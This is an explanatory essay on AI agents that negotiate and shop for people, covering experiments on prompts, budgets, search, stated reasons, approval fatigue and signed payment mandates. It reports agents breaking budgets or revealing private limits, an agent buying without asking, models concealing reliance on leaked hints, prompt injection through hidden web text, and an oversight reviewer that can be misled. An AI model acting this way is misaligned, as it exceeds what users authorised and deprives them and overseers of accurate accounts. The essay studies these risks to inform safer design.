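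Instructions played a much larger role in the MIT negotiation competition, which Michelle Vaccaro, Jared Curhan and colleagues ran in February 2025. Entrants wrote their own prompts and tested them on the sale of a used lamp before submitting them. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes two of the entries. "The Art of the Deal" was told to use "ruthless tactics" and ignore fairness. Other agents kept walking away from it, so it struggled to gain anything. "Therapist 2.0" was told to put building rapport above everything else ("You aren't a negotiator, you're a therapist"), but also to use everything it learned from listening to squeeze value out of the deal. It did well at both closing deals and getting good terms.

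Walsh explains in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that aggressive agents sometimes got strong terms when the other side stayed and made a deal. Curhan adds that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives. For example, a tenant with nowhere else to live may have to put up with an aggressive agent.

The competition's design maximised the effect of each entrant's instructions. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and the organisers told it to pretend it had never learned anything about negotiation and to take all its behaviour from the entrant's instructions. The entries therefore differed only in their instructions. In a rental negotiation, the agents' average scores ranged from about 1,400 points to almost 2,500.

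In a third experiment, described in *Agentic Interactions* by Imas, Lee and Misra, people wrote a "strategic playbook" for agents haggling over a used Toyota Camry. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, which left $4,000 to divide. Each participant wrote instructions for both roles and could run as many practice negotiations as they liked. Their bonus depended on how much of the $4,000 their agents captured, so everyone had the same goal. Other participants haggled over the same car in person.

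People bargaining for themselves mostly split the money evenly. *Agentic Interactions* (2026) reports that the agents' results were, if anything, more spread out, even though one might expect copies of the same software to behave alike. To find out why, Imas and colleagues turned each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the content of a text. The embeddings accounted for 63% of the variation in outcomes. The prompt writers' personal characteristics, such as demographics and personality, accounted for about 17%. The agents knew nothing about those characteristics, so the characteristics could only have affected outcomes through what people wrote. *Agentic Interactions*, Bronevetsky's (2026) notes on a talk by Imas, reports that the agents also showed a gender gap, but in the opposite direction from the one among humans.

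| | Project Deal | MIT competition | Used-car experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the instructions | A short interview with Claude | Prompts written and tested by entrants | Playbooks written and tested by participants |
| What the agents traded | Participants' own belongings | A chair, a job contract and a rental contract | One car |
| What differed between agents | Model and instructions | Instructions only | Mainly instructions |
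| Effect of instructions | None found for aggressiveness | Large | Large |

Most of the apparent conflict comes from what each experiment allowed to vary. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) similarly separates differences in results due to the principal, the prompt and the company that provides the model. If everybody in a market uses the same model, the model can't explain differences between their results, however much switching models would matter. Anthropic also looked at a single feature of the instructions, whereas an embedding represents the whole text. Participants in Project Deal answered one interviewer's questions instead of writing their own prompts, which probably reduced the effect of differences in how well people can instruct an AI.

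Imas and colleagues found "not much of a difference" when they tried better models, while Anthropic found that the model mattered more than the instructions. The tasks may explain the disagreement. An agent selling the Camry had only a price to settle, with a known price range and a detailed playbook. An agent in Project Deal had to find trading partners, price items such as a spray-painted jack-o'-lantern and improvise from a few remarks, so the outcome depended more on the model. No experiment has tested this explanation, and results from other tasks are mixed. *LLM Rationalis?* compared people with four language models and found that better models were not better negotiators. But Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, found that an agent running on GPT-5 matched or beat trained business students.

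*Agentic Interactions* calls the ability to get an AI agent to pursue one's goals "machine fluency", and warns that it could become a new source of inequality. Two people who want the same thing can get different deals because one of them writes better prompts. According to Bronevetsky's notes, the examples of bad prompts shown to participants only set strict boundaries, such as a highest and a lowest price, while the good ones described a strategy. A price limit lets a tenant control the most they might pay, but it doesn't tell the agent how to get a better price.

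### Agents that overspend

Agents also have to keep to the price limits they are given. *The Automated but Risky Game* tested this by having nine language models haggle with each other over electronics, vehicles and real estate. Each buyer's agent had a budget it must not exceed, ranging from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the seller's cost. At the lowest budget, the only right choice was to walk away.

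Qwen2.5-7B had the worst record, breaking its budget in about 12% of cases, followed by GPT-3.5 with about 6%. Those models are long out of date, but better ones overspent too. OpenAI's o3 was the best negotiator overall, yet it broke its budget in 2.7% of cases, compared with 0.4% for the much less capable GPT-4o-mini. An agent that gets good prices therefore doesn't necessarily respect its limits. Every breach happened when the budget was below the retail price, so people with the least to spend were most at risk. The remedy is the one Zhu and colleagues proposed for the chip game, a separate program that blocks any offer outside the limits. Such a program is easy to build when the limit is a price.

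Generous budgets caused a different problem. Some agents paid more than the retail price, typically after the seller asked for their budget, they revealed it, and the seller aimed for that figure. The agents had been instructed to keep their budgets private unless they really had to disclose them. Rowan's cowboy did something similar when it advertised that it had $100 to spend. Everyone in that market already knew that everyone else had $100, but they didn't know that Rowan might spend all of it on a bike.

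Agents with bigger budgets also won smaller discounts, with a gap of nearly 9 percentage points between the highest and lowest budgets. The paper takes this as a sign that they settled too early. Part of the gap may be arithmetic, because an agent with $15,000 can't accept an $18,000 offer and can only make deals with a larger discount. But if the agents do treat a budget as a target, a tenant who authorizes $1,400 to be safe may end up paying close to that.

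The paper also measured how much a weaker agent costs its user, with deals between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, a strong Chinese model, as the baseline. Buyers with a weaker agent paid 1% to 2% more than the baseline price, while sellers with a weaker agent received 7% to 14% less. These figures compare prices, although Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* and, in places, the paper itself describe the sellers' loss as up to 14% of profit. The fall in profit would be larger. If an item costs the seller $80 and would normally sell for $100, a 14% lower price cuts the profit from $20 to $6.

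Buyers still have reason to worry. The strong seller gave even the strong buyer a discount of only 6%, so a weak buyer could lose at most that 6% before paying the full retail price. Project Deal had no retail prices, and using the weaker model cost buyers almost as much as it cost sellers. The averages also depend heavily on real estate, with a typical payment of about $1.4 million, so 2% came to nearly $30,000. Jiaxin Pei, who co-wrote the paper, told Stanford HAI that he would "not at all" trust an AI to negotiate his next car purchase.

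### Equal budgets and unequal agents

*Virtual Agent Economies* warns that people with more capable assistants will get better deals, and that the gap could widen because agents can bargain so often. One proposal is to give every user's agent the same starting budget in a special currency. The idea comes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who imagined shipwrecked people bidding for everything on their island, each starting with the same number of clamshells. The division is fair when nobody prefers someone else's bundle to their own.

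Equal budgets would remove one source of inequality. If two families' agents wanted the same holiday flat, the richer family couldn't win by outspending the other, as long as nobody could add ordinary money to their agent's account.

But Project Deal was close to a test of this proposal, and it suggests that equal budgets don't make up for unequal models. Everyone started with $100, and people with Haiku still completed fewer deals at worse prices. Even when agents have the same budget, the model affects how much they get for each dollar. Dworkin's test of fairness also assumes that people can see what others have. The seller who got $38 would have preferred $65, but had no way of knowing about the higher price.

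It would be hard to determine how much extra budget would make up for having a weaker agent. Some of the extra money could also go to sellers, if buyers' agents reveal their budgets and bargain less when they have more to spend.

Dworkin's islanders bid against each other in an auction, where everyone faces the same prices. In Project Deal, agents haggled over each price privately, which rewards skill at haggling. *Virtual Agent Economies* favours auctions, and the right kind would help. In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, for example, an agent can't do better than bid exactly what the item is worth to its principal. Haiku could do that as well as Opus, but someone would still have to tell it what the item is worth, including that a second snowboard is worth nothing to its principal.

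## Shopping agents whose searches and reasons are hidden

Someone who sends an agent shopping can't see the sellers it passed over, just as the seller of the folding bike in Project Deal couldn't see what a better agent would have got for it. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft Research study, measured how much customers lose this way by simulating a market in which the researchers knew every price in advance.

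### Ordering dinner in a simulated market

The main version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented. The businesses were Mexican restaurants in one market and home-improvement contractors in the other. Every customer and business had its own AI agent. A customer's agent received a request, such as a plate of crispy flautas from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. It could search a directory, send messages and pay for an offer. The directory gave only names and descriptions, so the agent had to ask the restaurants' agents about prices and amenities.

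An order had value only if it met every requirement:

*customer's gain = value of the order (zero if anything is missing) − price paid*

The researchers set the value at twice the average price. If flautas cost $11 on average, a $10 plate from a restaurant with both amenities left the customer $12 better off. An $8 plate from a restaurant without live music left the customer $8 worse off.

Bansal and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and three smaller models that anyone can download. When the agents started with the three best-matching businesses, several came close to the best possible result. They did worse when they had to write their own search queries and go through pages of results. Even then, the commercial models did better than a rule of buying from the cheapest restaurant that had the right dishes.

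### More results, worse orders

The researchers then varied the number of search results from 3 to 100. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, a web article about the same experiment, gives approximate figures for five models in the restaurant market. The best possible total gain for the 100 customers was about $2,200.

| Model | Messages per customer, 100 results | Total gain, 3 results | Total gain, 100 results |
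|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5 to 10 | $1,850 | $1,700 |
| GPT-4o | 5 to 10 | $1,550 | $1,450 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Over 110 | $1,700 | $1,350 |
| GPT-5 | About 40 | $2,000 | $1,100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10 to 15 | $1,800 | $600 |

The article's text gives GPT-5's last figure as $1,400, but its chart shows about $1,100, which matches the 44% loss in the paper. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it might have done better at its normal setting.

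Every model did worse when it had more options. For Claude Sonnet 4, the loss was about $12 per customer, partly because it often contacted businesses that didn't sell what the customer wanted. Most agents looked at very few of their options. GPT-4.1 sent at most ten messages, so it could have contacted at most ten businesses on a list of 100.

Contacting more businesses didn't help much. Gemini sent over 110 messages per customer and lost about 21% of its customers' gains, while GPT-4.1 lost 8%. A customer would probably be falsely reassured to hear that their agent had asked a hundred restaurants.

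### The first offer usually won

In a separate test, the researchers recorded whether agents bought from the first, second or third business to make an offer. In Microsoft's published figures, GPT-4o always took the first offer, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took it 93% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 87%. The lowest rate in the paper for a model that completed its purchases was 60%, for GPT-4.1 when hiring contractors.

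The paper describes this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for speed over quality, which overstates the evidence. GPT-4.1 took the first contractor's offer 60% of the time and the third's 13%, a ratio of only about 4.5. Nearly all the published percentages are multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests about 15 purchases per model, so a single purchase could double or halve some of these ratios.

The test also counted which offer won without measuring what the losing offers were worth. In a companion test of whether agents favour the top of a list, the three businesses were identical. If they were identical here too, the customer lost nothing by taking the first offer. The falling gains in the table are better evidence of harm. Bansal and colleagues hypothesise that the two findings are connected, because a longer list leads to more conversations with unsuitable businesses, which makes an agent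 that accepts an early offer more likely to accept a bad one.

The habit of accepting the first suitable offer looks real, since it appeared in nearly every model. It rewards a restaurant for answering faster instead of cooking better or charging less. A tenant's agent with the same habit would sign with the first suitable landlord to reply, and the tenant would never hear about any who replied later.

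### What newer models do

The closest follow-up, Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* from May 2026, tested newer models on a different task. A buyer's agent haggled with one seller over one product, and the seller's opening price was always above the most the buyer would pay. *SocialReasoning-Bench* scored the share of the surplus that the agent won for the buyer. It also scored the agent's diligence, meaning how often its steps matched those of a competent negotiator, who gathers information first, opens with a favourable offer and concedes late.

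GPT-4.1 was careless and got a poor result in 95% of the tasks. The newer models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, bargained diligently instead of simply taking what they were offered, but in roughly 90% of tasks they won less than half of the surplus, and typically almost none of it. Telling GPT-5.4 to fight for the best possible outcome raised its average share by only 12 percentage points. A customer who read through the haggling and found it competent could therefore still have got a terrible price. The test had only one seller, so it couldn't measure whether these models would wait and compare several offers.

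*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) tested how AI models compare options by having 28 of them choose between real New York hotels. Each choice appeared twice, with the order reversed the second time. Five small models picked the first hotel listed 88% to 100% of the time, whichever hotel it was. The stronger models responded to price and quality, but their choices differed widely. On the same tasks, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393.

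In one task, a three-star hotel in Hell's Kitchen cost $148 and had a review score of 8.0, while a four-star hotel in Times Square cost $281 and had a score of 8.2. GPT-5.4 chose the cheaper hotel and Phi-4 Mini chose the more expensive one. Either could suit a given traveller, but the traveller hadn't expressed a preference, so the choice depended on the model.

Even models from the same family differed in how much they would pay for better reviews. Kireyev estimates that, for a room at around $250, GPT-5.4 would pay $107 for one more point on the ten-point review scale. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini would pay $222, and the smallest, Nano, $500. A company that moved customers to a smaller model to save money would also change what they buy, and the customers would be unlikely to notice.

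### Dropped options and doubtful reasons

Suppose an agent books a $281 hotel and explains that it has excellent reviews. The traveller can't see the agent's search, so they don't know that it dropped a room with nearly the same score for $133 less. Even if the agent shows them both hotels, they can't tell whether the reviews were the real reason for its choice or whether it would have picked whichever hotel came first.

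Hidden searches are an easier problem than hidden reasons, because the software has usually recorded what it found and whom it contacted. Müller (2025), in *Deep Opacity in AI*, uses "shallow opacity" for cases where the people affected don't know what a system does, and distinguishes these from cases where the experts who analyse the system don't know either. Hidden reasons can be of the second kind, since the developer may have the complete log of a purchase and still not know why the agent made that choice. A provider's commercial interests could also influence an agent without appearing in the options or reasons it presents.

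Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) show in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* that a shopping agent's choice can depend heavily on details a customer would never ask about. They gave agents running on 17 models two similar products in an online shop and told them to buy the better one. Then they changed prices and ratings, or added a line of text such as a claim that the product was a best seller. In the basic version of the experiment, such a line made GPT-4o about 31 percentage points more likely to choose the product. For thirty people given the same choices, the increase was about 10 points. GPT-4.1 Nano favored whichever product it saw first by 89 points.

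Cherep and colleagues also count a strong response to customer ratings as a bias. That is less convincing, because an agent told only to buy "the best product" has few better clues. Favouring the first product on the screen or trusting a seller's slogan is harder to defend. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) measures a slogan's effect as the price increase that would offset it. If an agent is equally likely to buy an unlabelled kettle for $45 and a "best-selling" one for $50, the label is worth $5 to the seller.

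### Do stated reasons match what drives the choice?

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text may not be an accurate record of why they chose. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) defines stated reasoning as faithful if it includes every factor that made an important difference to the decision and correctly describes how those factors worked together. Reasoning can be logical throughout and still fail this standard, as when someone invents a respectable argument for a choice they have already made.

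*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer. Young then checked whether the models had mentioned the hint in the 10,506 cases where they gave the wrong answer it suggested.

| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
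| Only in its private reasoning | 55.4% |
| In both the reasoning and the visible answer | 32.4% |
| Nowhere | 11.8% |
| Only in the visible answer | 0.5% |

A person who read only the answers would have missed the hint in two thirds of these cases. Step-3.5-Flash mentioned the hint only in its private reasoning 95% of the time, while Qwen3.5-27B did so 20% of the time. The models were fairly open about following a professor, but their answers usually didn't mention that they had used unauthorized information.

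The size of the gap is less certain, because Young detected mentions by searching for keywords. Words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation" are more likely to appear by chance in reasoning that runs to thousands of words than in a short answer. Young acknowledges that other methods can give very different rates. *Lie to Me* (2026), which also tested 12 open-weight models, found that the most and least faithful differed by about 50 percentage points, so a result for one model may not hold for another.

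*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) also provides evidence that stated reasons are informative. In its test, one model answers a question and explains its answer, and a second model predicts what the first would answer if some details of the question changed. If the explanation improves the predictions, it must contain information about how the first model decides. Predictions improved for every model in the study, and a model's own explanations helped more than explanations from another source.

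The two findings are compatible. A hotel agent that says it prefers cheap rooms may be describing most of its bookings correctly while leaving out that it takes the first hotel on the list when prices are close. Cherep and colleagues found that the factors shopping agents mentioned in their notes broadly matched the ones that affected their choices in the experiments. But this match holds on average, so the notes may not explain the particular purchase a customer wants to know about.

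### Vaassen's argument that opacity undermines autonomy

If the hotel is good, it isn't obvious why the traveller should care what decided the booking. Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, offers a reason, which concerns algorithms used in decisions such as bail, medical diagnosis and hiring. The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Being autonomous includes being able to shape your life effectively according to your own goals and preferences.
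2. To do that, you need to know what the outcomes in your life depend on, because this tells you what to change.
3. An opaque algorithm produces an outcome without explaining what it depended on.
4. So when an opaque algorithm makes a life-changing decision, it can prevent you from working towards a different outcome, and this undermines your autonomy.

A job applicant who learns they were rejected for lacking a certificate can get one, but without knowing the reason they can only apply again and hope for a different result.

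Vaassen's job applicants face an algorithm that somebody else chose, whereas a shopping agent works for the person who can't see its searches or reasons. The second step still applies to shopping agents. If a tenant's agent rejects every flat because it treats a preference for quiet streets as a strict requirement, the tenant needs to know that in order to correct it. But the tenant can also overrule the agent or switch to another, which the job applicant can't do, so opacity does less damage as long as the tenant suspects that something is wrong. The fourth step restricts the argument to life-changing decisions. A lease might qualify, but ordering a plate of flautas doesn't, and it would take a further argument to show that a thousand small purchases together do.

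One could object that clients can't see a human broker's reasoning either. If they keep their autonomy anyway, opacity can't be what takes it away from people who use shopping agents.

The best reply is that the argument requires people to know only roughly what would have changed the outcome, not to see inside anyone's head. Clients know a good deal about this with a broker because they share so much common sense. A client wouldn't think to ask whether the broker would have recommended the other flat if its advertisement had been at the top of the page, but for some of the models in Kireyev's test, position on the page was the only thing that mattered.

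The reply has limits, because people are also open to such influences. Cherep and colleagues cite an experiment in which people choosing between two items favoured the first by around 30%. The strongest models in Kireyev's test chose mainly on price and quality, as a sensible broker would. A tester can also give an AI agent the same choice again with the order reversed, whereas a broker would remember the first time. So although an ordinary client would find an AI agent's reasons harder to guess than a broker's, a determined tester could uncover them more easily. Some clients may reasonably decide that they don't need reasons if the agent reliably finds better flats, provided they know they are giving them up.

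### When an explanation makes people less careful

Having the agent explain itself is the natural remedy for hidden reasons, but explanations seemed to make people's decisions worse in an experiment that the consultancy Okoone reported on in August 2026. The underlying study is *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025).

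Lane's *The Explainable Edge for Subjective Evaluations* reports an experiment with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for ideas with a social benefit. The researchers asked 228 people, 72 experts and 156 community screeners, to screen 48 entries to a global health challenge, which produced 3,002 decisions. One group worked without AI, another saw a language model's recommendation to pass or reject each entry, and a third saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

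According to Okoone, people who saw an AI recommendation agreed with it about 75% of the time, with or without a rationale, while people who worked alone reached the same verdict as the AI 54% of the time. Recommendations alone brought people's decisions closer to those of four human experts, but adding a rationale removed the improvement. The rationales had the most effect when the AI recommended rejection. They led people to reject more entries that the experts would have kept, though fewer weak entries got through.

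The abstract by Lane and colleagues is milder. It reports that both groups with AI, including the one given rationales, did better than the group without it, and that the rationales increased compliance without improving quality over the bare recommendations. This suggests that an explanation can make people more willing to follow an AI without helping them notice when it is wrong. Four experts can also misjudge an early idea, so some of the "errors" may not have been errors.

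The result about rejections matters most for a shopping agent, since nearly all its decisions are rejections. If it wrongly tells a tenant that a flat was "poorly suited to your lifestyle", the tenant may accept this, never visit the flat, and so never discover the mistake. A persuasive explanation could therefore do more harm than a list of addresses with no explanation.

The same caution would be useful where wrongly accepting something is the greater danger, as with a fraudulent listing. Whether people can check the explanation probably matters too. A tenant can quickly confirm that a building has no lift, but a busy screener can't easily confirm that a health project won't scale. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* shows that explanations contain useful information, but its predictors were other models, which, unlike people, don't get tired or impressed by good prose.

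### Near misses, reversed lists and "what would have changed my mind"

When customers can't see an agent's search, the agent could list the options it rejected. The list should come from the software's record of the search, because a model that writes it from memory may leave options out or make them up. A list of a hundred rejected flats would overwhelm most people, so the agent might instead give the number found and the number contacted, then two or three near misses with the term each one failed on. None of the studies above tested such a list on customers.

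Researchers found that starting the search with three well-matched businesses brought several agents close to the best possible result, but somebody has to pick the three, and the customer can't see how they do it. An agent could also wait for several offers before paying, which would counter the tendency to accept the first offer, but Bansal and colleagues didn't test this.

When an agent's reasons are hidden, it could state what would have changed its choice, for example, "I would have booked the cheaper hotel if its review score had been 7.8 or higher." This gives the traveller the knowledge that Vaassen's second step requires, and it can be tested. In the example above, the cheaper hotel scored 8.0, so the traveller would know that the explanation was false. In less obvious cases, software could change the score, run the choice again and see whether the booking changes. *Efficient Reasoning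 Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) compares models in a similar way, by checking whether their reasoning helps to predict their answers to altered questions. None of these studies tested whether shoppers choose better when given such statements.

Customers can also leave less for the agent to decide by stating their preferences. When Cherep and colleagues told agents that the user didn't trust expert recommendations, the effect of those recommendations almost disappeared. However, the agents treated these preferences as nearly absolute rules. Those told that the user was on a tight budget chose the cheaper product almost regardless of anything else, so a tenant who mentions that money is tight may get the cheapest flat available even if it is damp.

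| Design | What it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| List of near misses from the search record | Hidden search | Not tested on customers |
| Short list of well-matched sellers | Poor search | Better results in simulation |
| Repeating the choice with the order reversed | Hidden reasons | Showed that five of 28 models mostly took whichever hotel came first, not tested as a product feature |
| Stating what would have changed the choice | Hidden reasons | Related tests on models, none on shoppers |
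| Telling the agent which cues to ignore | Unwanted influences | Worked in simulated shopping, but bluntly |
| Giving reasons for and against each option | Uncritical acceptance | Proposed by Lane and colleagues, not tested |

An ordinary customer can't run most of these checks and would have to rely on someone else's results, which are still incomplete. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that Anthropic and OpenAI publish some tests of whether their models' reasoning is faithful, but that they use different methods and that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set.

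## Approvals and spending mandates in consumer agents

Customers who can't see an agent's search or its reasons can still require it to ask before it pays. How much this protects them depends on what the agent asks about and whether they read the question.

Many people now have an agent that could spend their money. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on October 21, 2026, that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts with the company's Muse agent in a month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*). That figure doesn't measure how many let Muse buy anything. OpenAI launched a rival, Dots, in September for its more expensive plans. Bonifacic (2026), in *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*, reports that subscribers who pay $20 a month got access on December 2.

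A dot, OpenAI's AI agent, keeps working after its user closes the chat. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that it has its own computer and browser in the cloud and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a dot that notices a television its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and requests a refund once the user approves. A dot can also watch several websites for apartments that match a person's budget and preferences. It needs approval to request the refund, but it could pass over a suitable apartment without asking the user.

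### What a dot may do without asking

*ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), by the security news site Xcelcor, sets out the rules in OpenAI's help pages. Xcelcor didn't test these rules on an account, so the article describes how OpenAI intends a dot to behave.

| Action | The user's part |
|---|---|
| Opening a new website | Approves each new site, if the setting is "Always ask" |
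| Signing in with a saved password | Approves once, and the dot stays signed in until the session expires |
| Paying or making a booking | Approves beforehand |
| Transferring money or changing a password | Takes over and does it personally |

OpenAI says it designed dots to ask before a payment, which is a weaker assurance than making payment impossible without approval. An earlier OpenAI agent, Operator, also had instructions to ask. In February 2025, Geoffrey Fowler of the *Washington Post* told it to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31, including delivery and other charges, without checking with him. OpenAI says it has added a separate check before dots act (*How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots*, 2026).

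Prompt injection through hidden text in a web page or email could also cause an unwanted purchase or message. OpenAI says its defences reduce this risk but don't eliminate it. The sign-in rule makes the risk more serious because approving a login once covers every visit until the session ends.

Users can also make the rules looser. For connected apps, OpenAI offers up to four settings: ask about everything, read freely but ask before making changes, take low-risk actions freely, or take all supported actions without asking. The third setting lets the software decide which actions are low-risk. When an action needs approval, OpenAI sometimes offers "Always allow" as well as "Allow once", so a person in a hurry to send one message may grant a standing permission. OpenAI's safety protections still apply to that permission.

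Withdrawing permission takes several steps. A user can pause or delete the dot, disconnect a password manager, or clear the cookies that keep the dot signed in to a site. It's harder to remove what the dot has learned. Xcelcor reports that users can't view or delete a dot's individual memories, and that switching off ChatGPT's memory stops further sharing but leaves the dot with what it already has. A tenant who once told a dot they wanted a two-year lease can tell it they've changed their mind, but can't check that the old preference is gone.

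Grok Bot, an agent from Elon Musk's company xAI, takes most actions on its own. For the rest, according to xAI's *Use Grok Bot*, it shows the user a card with the proposed action and waits for approval. Users can list actions that always require a card, and text in an email or on a web page doesn't count as a request from the user. If the work began without the user, for example as part of a routine, xAI says the approval request expires after about ten minutes. A user who is asleep may miss out on a flat this way, but the agent presumably won't rent it without their approval. Under the veto window that Zhu and colleagues proposed, the agent would go ahead if the user didn't respond.

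### Requests that nobody reads

Approval fatigue is the tendency of people who have seen many requests to accept new ones without examining them. The best data on it come from agents that write software, because they ask for permission often. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission requests.

That doesn't prove that people had stopped reading, since most of the requests may have been harmless. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give figures for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, that suggest most of its requests are. Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer where it can do little damage, and needs permission for anything outside it. In a typical sample of 10,000 actions within OpenAI, 720 needed permission. A second AI agent reviewed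 those 720 and approved 713.

If the reviewer was roughly right, a person who approved all 720 requests without reading them would have made the correct decision 99% of the time. Careful reading would have helped with about one request in a hundred, and people soon learn that it's usually a waste of time. So a high approval rate fits both a careful user with a well-behaved agent and a user who has stopped reading the requests.

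The ways people avoid approval requests are better evidence of fatigue. Trębacz and colleagues report that some users switch to a mode with no restrictions, and others approve commands they don't fully understand. Within OpenAI, a "sizable minority" had told Codex that it could run any command beginning with the word "python". Python is a programming language, so this permission covers almost anything a computer can do. One person had given standing permission for a command that starts another copy of Codex with its safeguards switched off. These users worked at an AI company, so a lack of technical knowledge is unlikely to explain their choices.

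More approval requests can also lead people to catch fewer mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent takes 100 actions a week, five of them mistakes, and its user has 30 minutes a week to check the agent's actions. The agent could ask about every action or only about the ten that look riskiest.

| | Asks about 10 actions | Asks about all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each request | 3 minutes | 18 seconds |
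| Mistakes among the requests | 4 | 5 |
| Chance of spotting each mistake | 90% | 30% |
| Mistakes caught, on average | 3.6 | 1.5 |

The agent that asks about everything makes 100 requests and shows the user one more mistake than the agent that makes ten, but the user catches fewer than half as many. To catch as many mistakes with 100 requests as with ten, the user would have to spot 72% of them while spending only 18 seconds on each request.

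The result depends on the agent choosing the right ten. If only one of the five mistakes is among them, the user catches 0.9 mistakes on average, fewer than with 100 hasty checks. Asking less often therefore helps little when the agent can't tell which of its actions are risky, and the user can't see the mistakes it failed to mention.

OpenAI had the second agent handle Codex's requests. That agent refused seven actions in the sample. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in three. With three interruptions instead of 720, the user has plenty of time to read each one. In tests with invented dangers, the second agent refused 99.3% of actions that came from hidden instructions and 90.3% of "overeager" ones, such as weakening a security setting or doing something irreversible that the user hadn't wanted. Trębacz and colleagues found ways to mislead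 it and warn against treating it as a guarantee.

An agent like this would be less useful for shopping. It looks for serious harm and for conflicts with what the user asked, and buying the second snowboard in Project Deal was neither. A reviewer reading the same conversation wouldn't have known about the first snowboard. The user would have known, but might have missed the approval request among a hundred others.

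### Making an agent hesitate

Tomašev and colleagues describe a zone of indifference in AI agents, a range of instructions they follow without scrutiny. Users who tap "approve" without reading have one too. When a compliant agent works for a tired user, neither may notice a bad instruction.

The danger grows when agents pass work to other agents. Suppose a tenant asks for a flat near their daughter's school. The tenant's agent turns this into "within one mile" and hands the search to a second agent, which finds a flat 0.9 miles away and tells a third to pay the deposit. But the flat is across a motorway from the school, so the walk takes an hour. The second and third agents followed their instructions, and none of those instructions was unsafe, so a safety filter would not have stopped the payment.

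To prevent this, Tomašev and colleagues want agents to question ambiguous requests, which they call "dynamic cognitive friction". In the example, before the third agent pays a non-refundable deposit, it might ask whether "near the school" means within walking distance.

The friction should vary with the task. Tomašev and colleagues say the features that matter include how easily someone can undo the result, how serious a failure would be, how easy the result is to check, and how much success is a matter of taste. By these standards, an agent could book a viewing without asking, because the tenant can cancel it. It should ask about the length of the lease, which binds the tenant for years and depends on their plans. An approval system that asks about every payment and nothing else gets some of this wrong, because it would ask about a $3 bus fare but not about an email telling the current landlord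 that the tenant is moving out.

Friction takes time and can annoy users. Another tenant may take the flat while the agent waits for an answer. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on designs that force people to think before they accept an AI's advice. These designs reduced over-reliance on the AI, but people found them less convenient or less satisfying to use. Users who find the questions annoying can turn them off, as some of OpenAI's employees did. In Yang's experiment, too, people were less likely to send their letter when the assistant first asked whether they wanted its opinion.

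Monitoring also adds to the cost of using an agent, and Tomašev and colleagues point out that an AI doing high-stakes work could need such close supervision that a human would be cheaper. A tenant who has to check every clause an agent negotiates might do better to pay a broker.

Getting the agent to recognise when it should hesitate is harder. Tomašev and colleagues note that current models tend to be overconfident even when they are wrong, and that a tendency to please people may make them less likely to challenge a request. An agent that is sure "near" means one mile has no reason to ask. The proposal is a framework, and nobody has yet shown that agents can identify ambiguous requests without also querying many clear ones.

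### Signing the limits in advance

A person can avoid most approval requests by setting limits before the agent starts. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched for some US subscribers on November 13, 2026, still requires approval for each purchase, but OpenAI expects people to eventually delegate purchases entirely, within limits on spending, categories or dates. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, explains that users review the items, the total and the card, then confirm with a fingerprint or a face scan. The system records what they allowed, and the card network issues a substitute card number so that neither the agent nor the shop sees the real one.

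In September 2025, Google published a design for such limits called the Agent Payments Protocol, a set of shared technical rules that shops, banks and makers of AI agents can adopt. Its central element is a mandate that the user signs digitally. Software calculates the signature, a code, from the mandate's text with a secret key. If anyone later changes even one character of the text, the signature no longer matches.

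Google's first published version of the protocol has three kinds of mandate. An intent mandate records what the user wants and on what conditions. A cart mandate lists the exact items and the price. A payment mandate shows the card network and the bank that an AI agent took part and whether the user was present.

| | User present | User absent |
|---|---|---|
| Before the search | The agent records the request | The user signs an intent mandate with a price limit, dates and other conditions |
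| When the agent finds something | The user checks the cart and signs it | The agent completes the cart itself if it meets the conditions |
| What the user has approved | These items at this price | Any purchase within the conditions |

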